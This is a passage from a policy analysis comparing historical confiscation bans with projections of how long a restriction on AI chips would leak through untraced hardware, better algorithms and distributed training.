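The boundary of the ban caused further uncertainty, because adding a large magazine could turn an ordinary semi-automatic into a military-style one, and owners could reverse some changes just as easily. Owners of AI chips could similarly split up a cluster to get below a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

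### The American ban on bump stocks

A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill more than 50 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the US government published a rule in December 2018 that reclassified them as machine guns. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy or surrender them. Owners who kept them faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence. The federal government offered no compensation.

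Officials estimated that Americans had between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. The Washington Times (2019) obtained records showing that people had surrendered 582 to the ATF by 4 April 2019, between 0.1% and 0.2% of the estimated total. Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, reposted the story as *Bump stock ban’s flop a bad omen for Democrats’ gun buyback plan*.

The true compliance rate must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Owners could also destroy a bump stock at home or give it to the local police. An ATF spokesman told the Toledo Blade (2019) that surrenders to the agency "would not provide an accurate number of compliance". PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* reports that the largest supplier, RW Arms, gave up about 60,000 unsold devices for destruction, which the count of 582 evidently excludes.

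RW Arms kept selling bump stocks until shortly before the deadline, with a countdown clock on its website, so the number in private hands probably grew after the government announced the ban. A long notice period for a ban on AI chips could have the same effect. Paying owners seems to have helped in Washington state, where a buyback was so popular that it ran out of money.

The ban ended in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Garland v. Cargill* that the ATF had exceeded its authority, because a rifle with a bump stock does not meet the legal definition of a machine gun. The plaintiff, Michael Cargill, had surrendered two of the devices under protest and then sued. Bump stocks are legal again under federal law, though some states ban them. Many people who obeyed the federal ban had already destroyed theirs, while those who hid them still had them. Chip owners who expected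 a court to overturn a ban would have a similar reason to delay complying.

### Radios in the occupied Netherlands

On 13 May 1943, the German occupiers ordered Dutch people to hand in their radios. They wanted to stop people listening to Radio Oranje, a programme that the Dutch government in exile broadcast from London. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte* ("Confiscation of Radios"), a page on a website about the wartime writer Curt Bloch, reports that the occupiers confiscated 840,000 of the country's 1.2 million radios, or 70%.

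The page gives no source for these figures, but the total is plausible. The Dutch post office registered more than a million radio connections in the 1930s, according to DBNL's *Meer dan miljoen radio's in Nederland*, though the count included homes that received programmes by wire. The occupiers therefore started with a partial list of owners.

Officials also had informers and sales records. A European catalogue of wartime archives lists a file of anonymous tips about people who had radios, EHRI's *Stukken betreffende het verkrijgen van anonieme tips over personen*, which runs from May 1943 to September 1944. It lists another file, EHRI's *Stukken betreffende het in beslag nemen van radiotoestellen*, on seizures and dealers' sales registers. The catalogue doesn't give the number of radios officials found this way.

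People who kept a radio risked a heavy fine or even death, according to the Crypto Museum, a Dutch site on the history of communications equipment. Many people handed in one radio and kept another. Radio amateurs and employees of the electronics company Philips also secretly built small receivers and hid them in cigar boxes and biscuit tins. The number of hidden radios could therefore grow.

DBNL's *Typiste, 28 jaar*, the wartime diary of an Amsterdam typist, records one radio owner's reasoning in June 1943. She thought the Germans had too much to sort through to keep track of everyone, so she decided to hand in nothing unless the checks proved so strict that she would have to give in by the time they reached the letter S. She also mentioned newspaper warnings that surrendered radios had to work.

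Those warnings were a response to the common trick of handing in discarded radios as decoys. Some people in the small town of Ootmarsum did this, according to Paul Budde History's *War Year 1943*. A town-hall employee there had seen a secret letter about the coming order and warned local dealers. The first call brought in 127 sets. The Germans then opened a second surrender period, until 20 October, which brought in only three more.

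New Zealand's police had little trouble with decoys. They assessed 58% of the guns as new or nearly new and only 2% as in poor condition. People may have handed in good guns because the police paid more for them. Officials collecting accelerators would have to test whether the chips worked, especially if they offered no payment.

Even if the 70% figure is right, the confiscation fell well short of its purpose. The remaining 360,000 sets were enough for one for every 25 people in a population of about nine million, and a family or group of neighbours could share a radio. The Anne Frank House, a museum in Amsterdam, describes people listening with the curtains drawn and the volume low. The recovery rate for AI chips could be similarly misleading, because many people can use the same cluster over a network.

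The confiscation also hurt the occupiers' own propaganda. Kuitenbrouwer (2019) explains in *The battle for neutrality* that members of the Dutch Nazi party could keep their radios. After the confiscation, the regime's leading broadcaster, Max Blokzijl, was mostly talking to people who already agreed with him.

### Sealed radios in North Korea

North Korea combines registration with a simple retrofit. Shops sell radios that receive only state stations. People who bring an ordinary radio into the country must register it, and technicians then fix the dial in place and seal it. Police and the heads of neighbourhood units make surprise visits to check the seals. Someone who listens to foreign broadcasts can end up in a labour camp.

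Some people still get around this by breaking the seal and repairing it before the next inspection. Others register one radio and hide a second, often a small one smuggled in from China. In 2010, the research group InterMedia interviewed North Korean refugees and travellers, and about a quarter said they had listened to foreign radio. The interviewees were not typical of the population, since many came from areas near the Chinese border. There are no reliable figures for how many radios the country has or how many still have working seals, so no one can calculate a recovery rate.

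North Korea's experience suggests that a physical control on an ordinary device needs continual inspection, even in one of the world's harshest states. A sealed enclosure around an AI chip would be much harder to open and repair than a radio, but someone who bought a second chip and kept it hidden would avoid the enclosure.

### Satellite dishes in Iran

Iran banned satellite dishes in 1995 to keep out foreign television. A dish needs a clear view of the sky, so most sit on roofs or balconies where police can see them. Police and militia members have raided buildings and removed dishes many times since then. In July 2016, officials destroyed 100,000 dishes and receivers at a ceremony in Tehran.

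The head of the Basij militia said at the time that a million people had given up their equipment voluntarily. But the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said the same month that about 70% of Iranians were breaking the law by owning a dish, and called for reform. Neither figure came from an independent count, but Jannati had little reason to exaggerate how many people disobeyed his government.

The ban failed mainly because dishes were cheap and easy to replace. The maximum fine was about $2,800, and a family that lost a dish could soon buy another from a smuggler or local workshop. Police could see the dishes but could not keep returning to millions of homes. The government also jammed foreign signals, which it could do without finding the dishes.

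### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a ban on computing is China's action against Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised computers that make huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and they receive new coins for a correct one. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the hash rate from the internet addresses miners use to connect to mining groups, called pools.

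China's share had already fallen from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. In May 2021, the central government announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. China's recorded share was zero in July and August but 22% in September.

The figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers thought many Chinese miners had hidden their locations by connecting through other countries, and later became less careful. The world hash rate is more reliable because analysts can estimate it from the public record of Bitcoin transactions. That rate fell by about half between mid-May and early July, so a large share of the machines did switch off.

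The ban left most machines intact. The Financial Times reported that 14 of the largest mining companies moved more than two million machines out of China in the following months. Between April and August 2021, the American share of the hash rate rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. By early 2022, the world hash rate had passed its earlier peak.

Some of the remaining miners divided their machines among several sites so that no site used a suspicious amount of electricity. CNBC described others who took power directly from small hydroelectric dams not connected to the main grid.

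Mining in China later grew again. The data company Hashrate Index put the country's share of the world hash rate at about 14% in October 2025. That share was lower than in April 2021, but China's hash rate was roughly twice as high because the world total had grown so much. Newer machines are faster, so the number of machines may have been smaller. Uncontrolled chips' share of the world's computing power could also fall while the amount they provide grows.

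### The cases side by side

The recovery rates below use the best available estimates, several of which are poor.

| Case | Estimated stock beforehand | Surrendered or removed | Time | Greatest threat to owners | Compensation | Quality of the stock estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, banned guns | 1.5 million | 640,000 (43%) | 12 months | Prison | A$304 million | Poor |
| New Zealand, all banned guns | 55,000–240,000 | 61,332 (26% or more) | 8 months | 5 years in prison | About NZ$120 million | Poor |
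| New Zealand, recorded military-style guns | 15,037 | 14,220 collected or accounted for (95%) | 8 months | 5 years in prison | Included above | Fairly good |
| United States, bump stocks | 280,000–520,000 | 582 surrendered to the ATF; number destroyed unknown | 3 months | 10 years in prison | None from the federal government | Poor |
| Netherlands, radios | 1.2 million | 840,000 (70%) | Several months | Death | None | Plausible but unsourced |
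| North Korea, radios | Unknown | Unknown | Decades | Labour camp | None | None |
| Iran, satellite dishes | Unknown | 100,000 destroyed at one event in 2016 | Since 1995 | Fine and loss of the dish | None | None |
| China, Bitcoin mining | 46% of world hash rate | Recorded share fell to 0%, then returned to 22% | 5 months | Loss of power and machines | None | Good for the world total, weaker for China |

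### Whether harsher punishment got more back

Recovery rates do not rise consistently with the severity of the punishment. The Germans had a partial list of radio owners in the Netherlands, and both the Dutch and Australian rates rely on doubtful totals, so the higher Dutch rate is weak evidence that fear works better than payment. New Zealand had the best result, with much milder penalties than the occupied Netherlands. The evidence from North Korea, Iran and the bump-stock ban is too weak to rank those cases.

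A simple calculation helps explain why records may matter more than severity. Suppose an owner can surrender a chip for a payment *C* or keep it and gain a benefit *B*. If the owner thinks the chance of getting caught is *p* and the penalty would cost *F*, keeping the chip is worthwhile when

B − C > p × F

If a chip would earn its owner another $40,000 and the government offers $15,000 for it, the owner gains $25,000 by keeping it. With a fine of $250,000, an owner who cares only about money will hide the chip if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If a sales record raises that chance to 90%, a $30,000 fine is enough to deter the owner. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed many studies of deterrence, likewise concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

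The calculation works less well for people who want chips for reasons other than money. Some Dutch people risked their lives for news of the war, and a group that wanted to build a forbidden model or resist a dictator might also take risks that no ordinary business would.

### Records, visibility and borders

Ownership records seem to help more than anything else, but they can also leak. In December 2019, a faulty change to New Zealand's buyback software exposed gun owners' details, and one user opened 436 people's records before police shut the system down. If a register of AI chips leaked, thieves and hostile governments could use it to find the chips.

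An item that can be detected in use is easier to find, but people find ways to hide its use. A diarist in DBNL's collection of Dutch wartime writing listened every day to a radio that a friend had built into an attic and fitted with headphones. Bitcoin miners could not hide their electricity use so easily, which helps explain why large Chinese mines closed within weeks. Satellite dishes in Iran were just as visible, but enforcement depended on removing them from individual homes.

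Searches and informers can find items that are missing from official records, but they require a lot of police. *NAZI POLICE RAIDS* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, repeated an argument from Dutch broadcasts in London that Germany could never bring in enough police to enforce all its orders. The report also claimed that Dutch people practically ignored the orders, which is hard to reconcile with 840,000 confiscated radios. But the argument about police numbers is sound and applies to any ban that covers a large part of the population.

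Movement across borders weakened several of these bans. Miners took their machines out of China, while smugglers brought radios into North Korea and dishes into Iran. A ruler who only wants to disarm opponents at home may succeed if chips leave the country, but for a treaty against dangerous AI, their departure is a failure unless the destination enforces the same rules.

### How AI chips differ from guns, radios and mining machines

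Confiscation should work better against large working clusters of AI chips than it did against guns. A rifle needs no electricity and can stay hidden under a floor for decades. An AI chip in storage is just as hard to find, but its owner can't train anything with it until it is running, and a large cluster needs power and cooling that could expose it. Confiscation would work less well against chips that someone stores in the hope that the ban will end or enforcement will weaken.

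Bitcoin mining is an imperfect comparison because mining machines hardly need to communicate. A miner can divide 1,000 machines among 50 buildings and lose almost no output, but a developer who did the same with 1,000 H100s would have much more trouble training a large model. Hiding a large training run by spreading it out would therefore probably be harder than hiding mining was under the ban. The ban is a better guide to the use of finished models, since separate groups of chips can each run their own copy.

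Accelerators are also harder to replace than most of the items in these cases. Dutch engineers could build radios from spare parts, and an Iranian family could buy another satellite dish. If governments controlled the few factories that make advanced chips, each accelerator they confiscated would permanently reduce the uncontrolled stock.

Gaming cards are more like the Dutch radios, because many ordinary people own them and official records of who owns them are poor. Suppose 100 million homes have a card and a police team can search ten homes a day. Ten thousand teams would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to search each home once. An owner could move a card to a friend's house in the meantime.

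PCs would be harder still to confiscate, because people need them for work, school and banking. A bump stock has few uses, so its owner loses little by giving it up, and a government loses nothing by banning it. A government that took away PCs would damage its own economy and tax collection. After the Dutch lost their radios, they could still listen to approved stations by wire. A government could similarly replace PCs with simple terminals connected to data centres that it controlled, but it would first have to build enough of both for the whole population.

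## How long a new restriction would leak

A new restriction could leak for two years or for more than twenty, depending on how one measures the leak. If every new accelerator had working controls and capacity kept growing as it has since 2022, legacy chips would provide less than a tenth of the world's AI computing after two years. But more than 80% of them would still work, and better algorithms would let their owners train more capable models on them each year. If chip production stopped, legacy chips would remain the whole supply, and a tenth of them could still be running after 24 years.

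### Three measures of leakage

Leakage is what a restriction fails to cover. It can be measured as the uncontrolled share of all computing capacity, the size of the largest uncontrolled cluster, or the size of the largest model that someone could train on uncontrolled hardware. That model's size depends on the size of the cluster, the length of the training run and the quality of the algorithms.

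These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose governments supervise all but 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and the largest hidden cluster has 1,000 H100s. Over the next two years, its owners buy 2,000 more from other holders of untraced chips. Meanwhile, world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year.

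| Measure | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled share of world capacity | 5% | 0.4% |
| Largest hidden cluster | 1,000 H100s | 3,000 H100s |
| Largest training run in 100 days | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Equivalent run with the original algorithms | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The uncontrolled share has fallen by more than 90%, yet the group can train a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. Conversely, if a treaty closed the chip factories and nobody supervised the old chips, the uncontrolled share would stay at 100% while every cluster slowly shrank.

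An exporting state that wants to keep a rival behind should care mostly about each side's share of computing power. A treaty against superintelligence has to limit the largest model, though inspectors will find it easier to count chips.

### A simple model of the stock

The model compares surviving old chips with new controlled ones:

old share = surviving old capacity / (surviving old capacity + new controlled capacity)

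If a fraction r of the surviving old chips fails each year and total working capacity multiplies by g, the old share after t years is

((1 − r) / g)^t

| Input | Main value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Old capacity at the start | 20 million H100-equivalents | 120 million or more after a delay |
| Old chips that fail each year | 9% | None, or few at first and more with age |
| Yearly growth in total capacity | 3.3-fold | From no growth to 4.1-fold |
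| Delay before new chips have controls | None | 18 months or 4 years |
| Old chips that governments bring under control | None | 50%, 90% or 95% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | None | Threefold or sixfold |

The model assumes that the controls on new chips work, that nobody retrofits the old ones, and that owners keep every chip until it fails. Rental prices support the last assumption. CNAS (2026) cites analyses showing that an H100 rents for more now than it did several years ago, because demand has grown faster than efficiency. The assumption would be too pessimistic if old chips quickly lost their value. The 9% failure rate probably makes the modeled stock shrink too fast in the early years.

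The starting figure is also almost a year old, and the stock may have tripled since then. That would triple the numbers of chips but wouldn't change the percentages below.

### If controlled chips keep arriving

With the main values, the old share falls each year to about 28% (0.91 / 3.3) of what it was the year before. That leaves 28% after one year, 8% after two and 2% after three.

| Yearly growth in total capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to reach 10% |
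|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 22% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 1.5 years |
| 3.3-fold | 28% | 8% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.8 years |
| 2.7-fold | 34% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% | 2.1 years |
| 2-fold | 46% | 21% | 9% | 2% | 2.9 years |
| Constant spending on chips | 51% | 30% | 19% | 8% | 4.5 years |
| No growth, only replacement | 91% | 83% | 75% | 62% | 24 years |

The rows from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold cover the 90% confidence interval for recent growth. The failure rate hardly matters in those rows because nearly all of the fall in the old chips' share comes from the addition of new chips. Even if no old chip ever failed, 3.3-fold growth would bring the old share down to 30% after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three.

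That makes the result sensitive to an investment boom. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At those rates, capacity would grow two- to threefold a year. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

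The constant-spending row assumes that companies keep spending what they spent in 2025, when they added about 13 million H100-equivalents, and that each dollar buys 30% more capacity every year. The old share then takes about four and a half years to fall to 10%, more than twice as long as with 3.3-fold growth.

Even in the faster cases, most of the old chips would remain usable. After three years of 9% annual losses, 15 million of the original 20 million H100-equivalents would still work, roughly as many as were in operation at the end of 2025. They would make up only 2% of the total because it would have grown to about 720 million.

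### If no new chips arrive

When production stops, all working chips are old ones, and the leak shrinks only as they fail. If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, half are left after about 7 years and a tenth after about 24. If chips instead wear out with age, as in the curve where 90% survive six years, half are left after 11 years and a tenth after 17. Wear-out therefore makes a restriction leak more in its early years and less later.

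A large hidden cluster could lose most of its chips and still be dangerous. Suppose it starts with 10,000 H100s, loses 9% of its remaining chips each year, and its owners can't get replacements. After 24 years, about 1,000 chips would still work. Running at half their rated speed, they would need 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Their draft would let monitored production continue, but the treaty's Executive Council could limit annual output to replacing old chips and "modest expansion". The limit is meant to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. If total capacity stayed constant, the old chips' share of it would fall by only 9% a year, as in the last row of the table. A halt would therefore remove most of the dilution that makes an exemption for old chips look tolerable, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues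 want to find and monitor those chips.

### If controls take years to develop

Both cases so far assume that controlled chips are ready on the day a restriction begins. CNAS estimates that hardening chips would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years for spreading them, which adds up to five and a half to eight years for the whole transition.

A chip project often takes 18 to 24 months from its start to installation in a production data centre, according to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). The low end of the CNAS range, 18 months, therefore leaves little time for failed designs or for outside experts to try to break the controls.

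Companies would keep selling uncontrolled chips while they waited. At 3.3-fold growth, 18 months multiplies the uncontrolled stock by 3.3^1.5, or about six.

| Yearly growth | Uncontrolled stock after 18 months | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8 times as large | 16 times |
| 3-fold | 5.2 times | 81 times |
| 3.3-fold | 6 times | 119 times |

The largest figure is probably unrealistic. A stock 119 times as large would contain 2.4 billion H100-equivalents. If each needed a kilowatt, as an H100 does with its cooling, they would use about two-thirds of the world's electricity. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but Petrie and Aarne also doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because computing would start to use a significant fraction of the electricity produced.

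Waiting 18 months to introduce controlled chips would leave six times as many uncontrolled chips three years after the controlled ones go on sale. Without the delay, 20 million uncontrolled H100-equivalents would fall to 15 million over those three years. With it, 120 million would fall to 90 million. The uncontrolled chips' share would be the same in both cases, falling to 28%, 8% and then 2%.

For this reason, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats controls that need a redesigned accelerator as less promising and calls retrofits "especially valuable". A less secure control can also be introduced sooner. CNAS suggested starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then adding protection that reveals tampering, and attempting full tamper-proofing only in later generations. If a weak lock is available after six months, the stock of chips without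 any lock grows only 1.8-fold in that time at the main growth rate. Some owners will break the lock, so introducing it early reduces the number of easily usable chips by more than it reduces what a skilled evader could obtain.

### What a census or confiscation would change

Governments could reduce the old stock immediately by confiscating chips, or by registering them and moving them into monitored buildings. In past bans, governments recovered about 95% of items with known owners and often between 25% and 70% of the rest. The table applies three recovery rates to 20 million H100-equivalents, then subtracts 9% of the remaining chips each year for failures.

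| Share brought under control | Left at once | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time for failures alone to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 12.5 million | 7.8 million | |
| 50% | 10 million | 6.2 million | 3.9 million | 7 years |
| 90% | 2 million | 1.2 million | 0.8 million | 24 years |
| 95% | 1 million | 0.6 million | 0.4 million | 32 years |

A census that reached 90% of the chips would reduce the number of uncontrolled chips as much on its first day as 24 years of hardware failures would. The number of old chips that remain uncontrolled therefore depends much more on recovery than on how long the hardware lasts. Recovery also works when production has stopped and no new chips are reducing the old chips' share of the total.

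Recovering chips also greatly reduces the uncontrolled share of capacity. If the recovered chips keep running under supervision and total capacity grows 3.3-fold, a 95% recovery leaves an uncontrolled share of 1.4% after one year and 0.1% after three.

The size of the largest uncontrolled cluster depends on which chips the government misses. In a census, it could recover 95% of all capacity and still miss a single military site with 50,000 chips. If it recovered only 80% but found every cluster above 1,000 chips, more chips would remain uncontrolled, but no large cluster would. A treaty body that fears one big training run would do better to search for the largest clusters first than to aim for a high overall percentage.

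### What the leftover chips could train

Whether the remaining chips matter depends on how long they would take to do what the restriction forbids. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without supervision. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a real training run might use half of that, so 16 of them perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second. The times for the treaty's two main thresholds are:

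10^22 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 / (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues calculate times half as long as these because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Their draft counts every operation equally, whatever number format the developer uses, so a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers would also reach the legal limit in half the time.

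Without replacements, the four-year run would probably take about five years, because with losses of 9% a year, only about 11 of the 16 chips would still work by the end of the fourth. Premise five, that the remaining chips are enough to do what the restriction forbids, is therefore weak for a group of 16 at the start of a restriction, but much stronger for larger groups.

| Hidden H100s in one cluster | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
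|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months |

A cluster of 100 H100s, far too small for satellites to find reliably, could cross the draft's upper limit within a year.

### A million chips in one place or many

A 95% recovery would leave about a million H100-equivalents unrecovered. They could perform 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if they were in one place with fast connections. If they were split into separate groups of 16, the total would be the same, but each group could perform only 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, so the largest single run would be 62,500 times smaller.

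The groups can't just combine their results at the end, because chips training one model have to keep exchanging their changes to the weights, which is slow between distant buildings. Without these exchanges, each of the 62,500 groups would produce a separate small model.

Start-ups have nonetheless trained models with up to 10 billion weights over the internet. Training a model of that size on a trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per fragment. That is above the draft treaty's lower threshold but well below its upper one.

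A larger network could matter even if it were inefficient. If 1,000 sites with 16 H100s each worked together at a tenth of the efficiency of a single cluster, they would match 1,600 H100s in one place and could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Such a network would violate the draft treaty, so its organisers would have to keep all 1,000 sites secret, and any site owner or internet provider might expose them.

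Experts differ on how seriously to take the risk of training spread across many sites. Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would require inspectors to cover small sites as well as large ones. Both could be right, since a small data centre has many chips sharing a good network connection and a home has neither. If the pessimistic assumption holds, the size of the largest single cluster will no longer be a good measure of how large a model can be trained, and governments will have to add up the capacity of all the clusters that could secretly be used together.

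### Better algorithms on shrinking hardware

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six.

A threefold or sixfold annual improvement in algorithms easily outweighs hardware failures. If 9% of a hidden cluster's chips fail each year and algorithms improve sixfold, the cluster's effective capacity multiplies by 0.91 × 6, or about 5.5, each year. With a threefold improvement, it multiplies by about 2.7. An improvement of about 10% a year would be enough to offset the failures.

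The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match a model that needs 10^24 FLOP with today's algorithms, assuming all 16 chips still work.

| When the training run starts | No better algorithms | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| In 1 year | 4 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| In 2 years | 4 years | 5 months | 40 days |
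| In 3 years | 4 years | 8 weeks | 1 week |

An evader with 16 chips would finish sooner by waiting a year for better algorithms than by starting now with today's. The exemption for small clusters could permit a prohibited level of ability within two or three years, even though it looks safe at the start.

Scher and colleagues calculate that the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink threefold every year to keep the same limit on AI ability. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after the second and less than one after the third. It would reach the rated speed of a single RTX 5090 gaming card after about four years, or two and a half if it had to shrink sixfold every year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor household computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

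These projections could be too steep for small clusters. The estimates describe average progress across many models, and some improvements may work well only in large training runs. A small group might also lack the leading companies' data, engineers or unpublished methods. But progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to almost two years of progress at the older rate.

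A restriction might slow the gains, because researchers test new methods by training models and limits on training would leave them with fewer and smaller experiments. Scher and colleagues would go further and ban research that advances general AI abilities. Training runs between the draft's two thresholds could use only methods on an approved list. They think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. However, AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the small number of skilled people may limit it less over time.

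The slowdown would have to be severe to make hidden capacity shrink. If a ban made researchers take ten years to achieve what they now achieve in one, a sixfold yearly gain would become a gain of about 20% a year. A hidden cluster that lost 9% of its chips each year would then still grow in effective capacity by about 9% a year. If the original gain was threefold, the cluster's effective capacity would grow by about 2% a year. Such a ban could still provide a lot of extra time, because 2% or 9% growth is far slower than the threefold or sixfold gains of recent years.

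How much a restriction can slow progress also depends on who imposes it. An export control leaves researchers elsewhere free to keep working and publishing, so owners of old chips in the restricted country can copy the published methods. A ruler who keeps the best laboratories' work secret might deny new methods to challengers at home, at least until someone leaks them or a foreign group publishes something similar.

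### Running models that already exist

The limits on training are a poor guide to the danger from finished models, which take far fewer chips to run. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of seven H100s. The million H100-equivalents left after a 95% recovery could therefore run more than 140,000 copies, and scattering the chips would hardly reduce that number.

Household devices add to this leak. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares Nvidia's data-centre GPUs with the processors in Apple's MacBooks, which export controls do not restrict. It concludes that MacBooks can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models, especially as capable models become smaller. Gomes mentions free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run compressed models on their own computers, where cloud companies cannot monitor them.

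Aarne and Petrie reply that small amounts of uncontrolled computing pose little danger if developers keep the weights of powerful models secure. Someone with a gaming card can't run a model without its weights. This is a good argument for protecting future models, but it doesn't apply to a dangerous model that the public has already downloaded. A restriction on new hardware would leak for as long as old machines could run that model, and recovering those machines at any realistic rate wouldn't stop a few people from using it.

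### Published estimates of the transition

Most published timetables fall between two and nine years, close to the stock model's result when development time is included. They differ in what counts as the end of the transition.

| Source and method | Development | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and Ansari, secure new chips | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, controls built into new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
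| Scher and colleagues, secure new chips | 2–5 years | 4 years | 6–9 years |
| Scher and colleagues, retrofits to tracked chips | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, retrofits | 1–2 years | 1 year | 2–3 years |

Petrie and Aarne base their spreading time on how long a generation of chips remains useful for developing frontier models. They add that the spreading time would lengthen if growth in computing slowed. At 3.3-fold growth, the older chips' share would be between 0.7% and 3% after 2.7 to 3.9 years, so their estimate fits the model well.

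*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the shortest timetable because a small security processor is simpler to design and manufacture than a new accelerator, and technicians can attach it to existing chips. New accelerators would need more than a year to make up most of the world's computing. But a retrofit programme that reached 90% of the stock in three years would leave 2 million of every 20 million H100-equivalents without controls.

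Harack and colleagues reach a similar timescale by different reasoning. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They account for both rapid algorithmic progress and scattered training. One of their schemes would install special verification hardware in data centres and check the results in another data centre that all sides trust. This scheme relies on states cooperating, so it would work better for declared sites than for hidden ones.

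The deepest disagreement is about whether a small number of untraced chips would still matter after the transition. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to leave so few that they would be comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming cards. They accept that better algorithms will make those chips more capable, but point out that the same advances help whoever has the most computing power. The leaders would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. In their view, governing the most advanced models would then be enough, even as old chips caught up with what those models could do a few years earlier.

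That reply is persuasive as long as controlled computing keeps growing and defence against the weaker models is possible. It suits an export control or a system of safety rules, but not a halt, which deliberately stops the leaders from improving while hidden groups may continue. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defenders could always keep up, and give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology that favours the attacker. If they are right, a model with a given level of ability stays dangerous however far ahead the leaders are.
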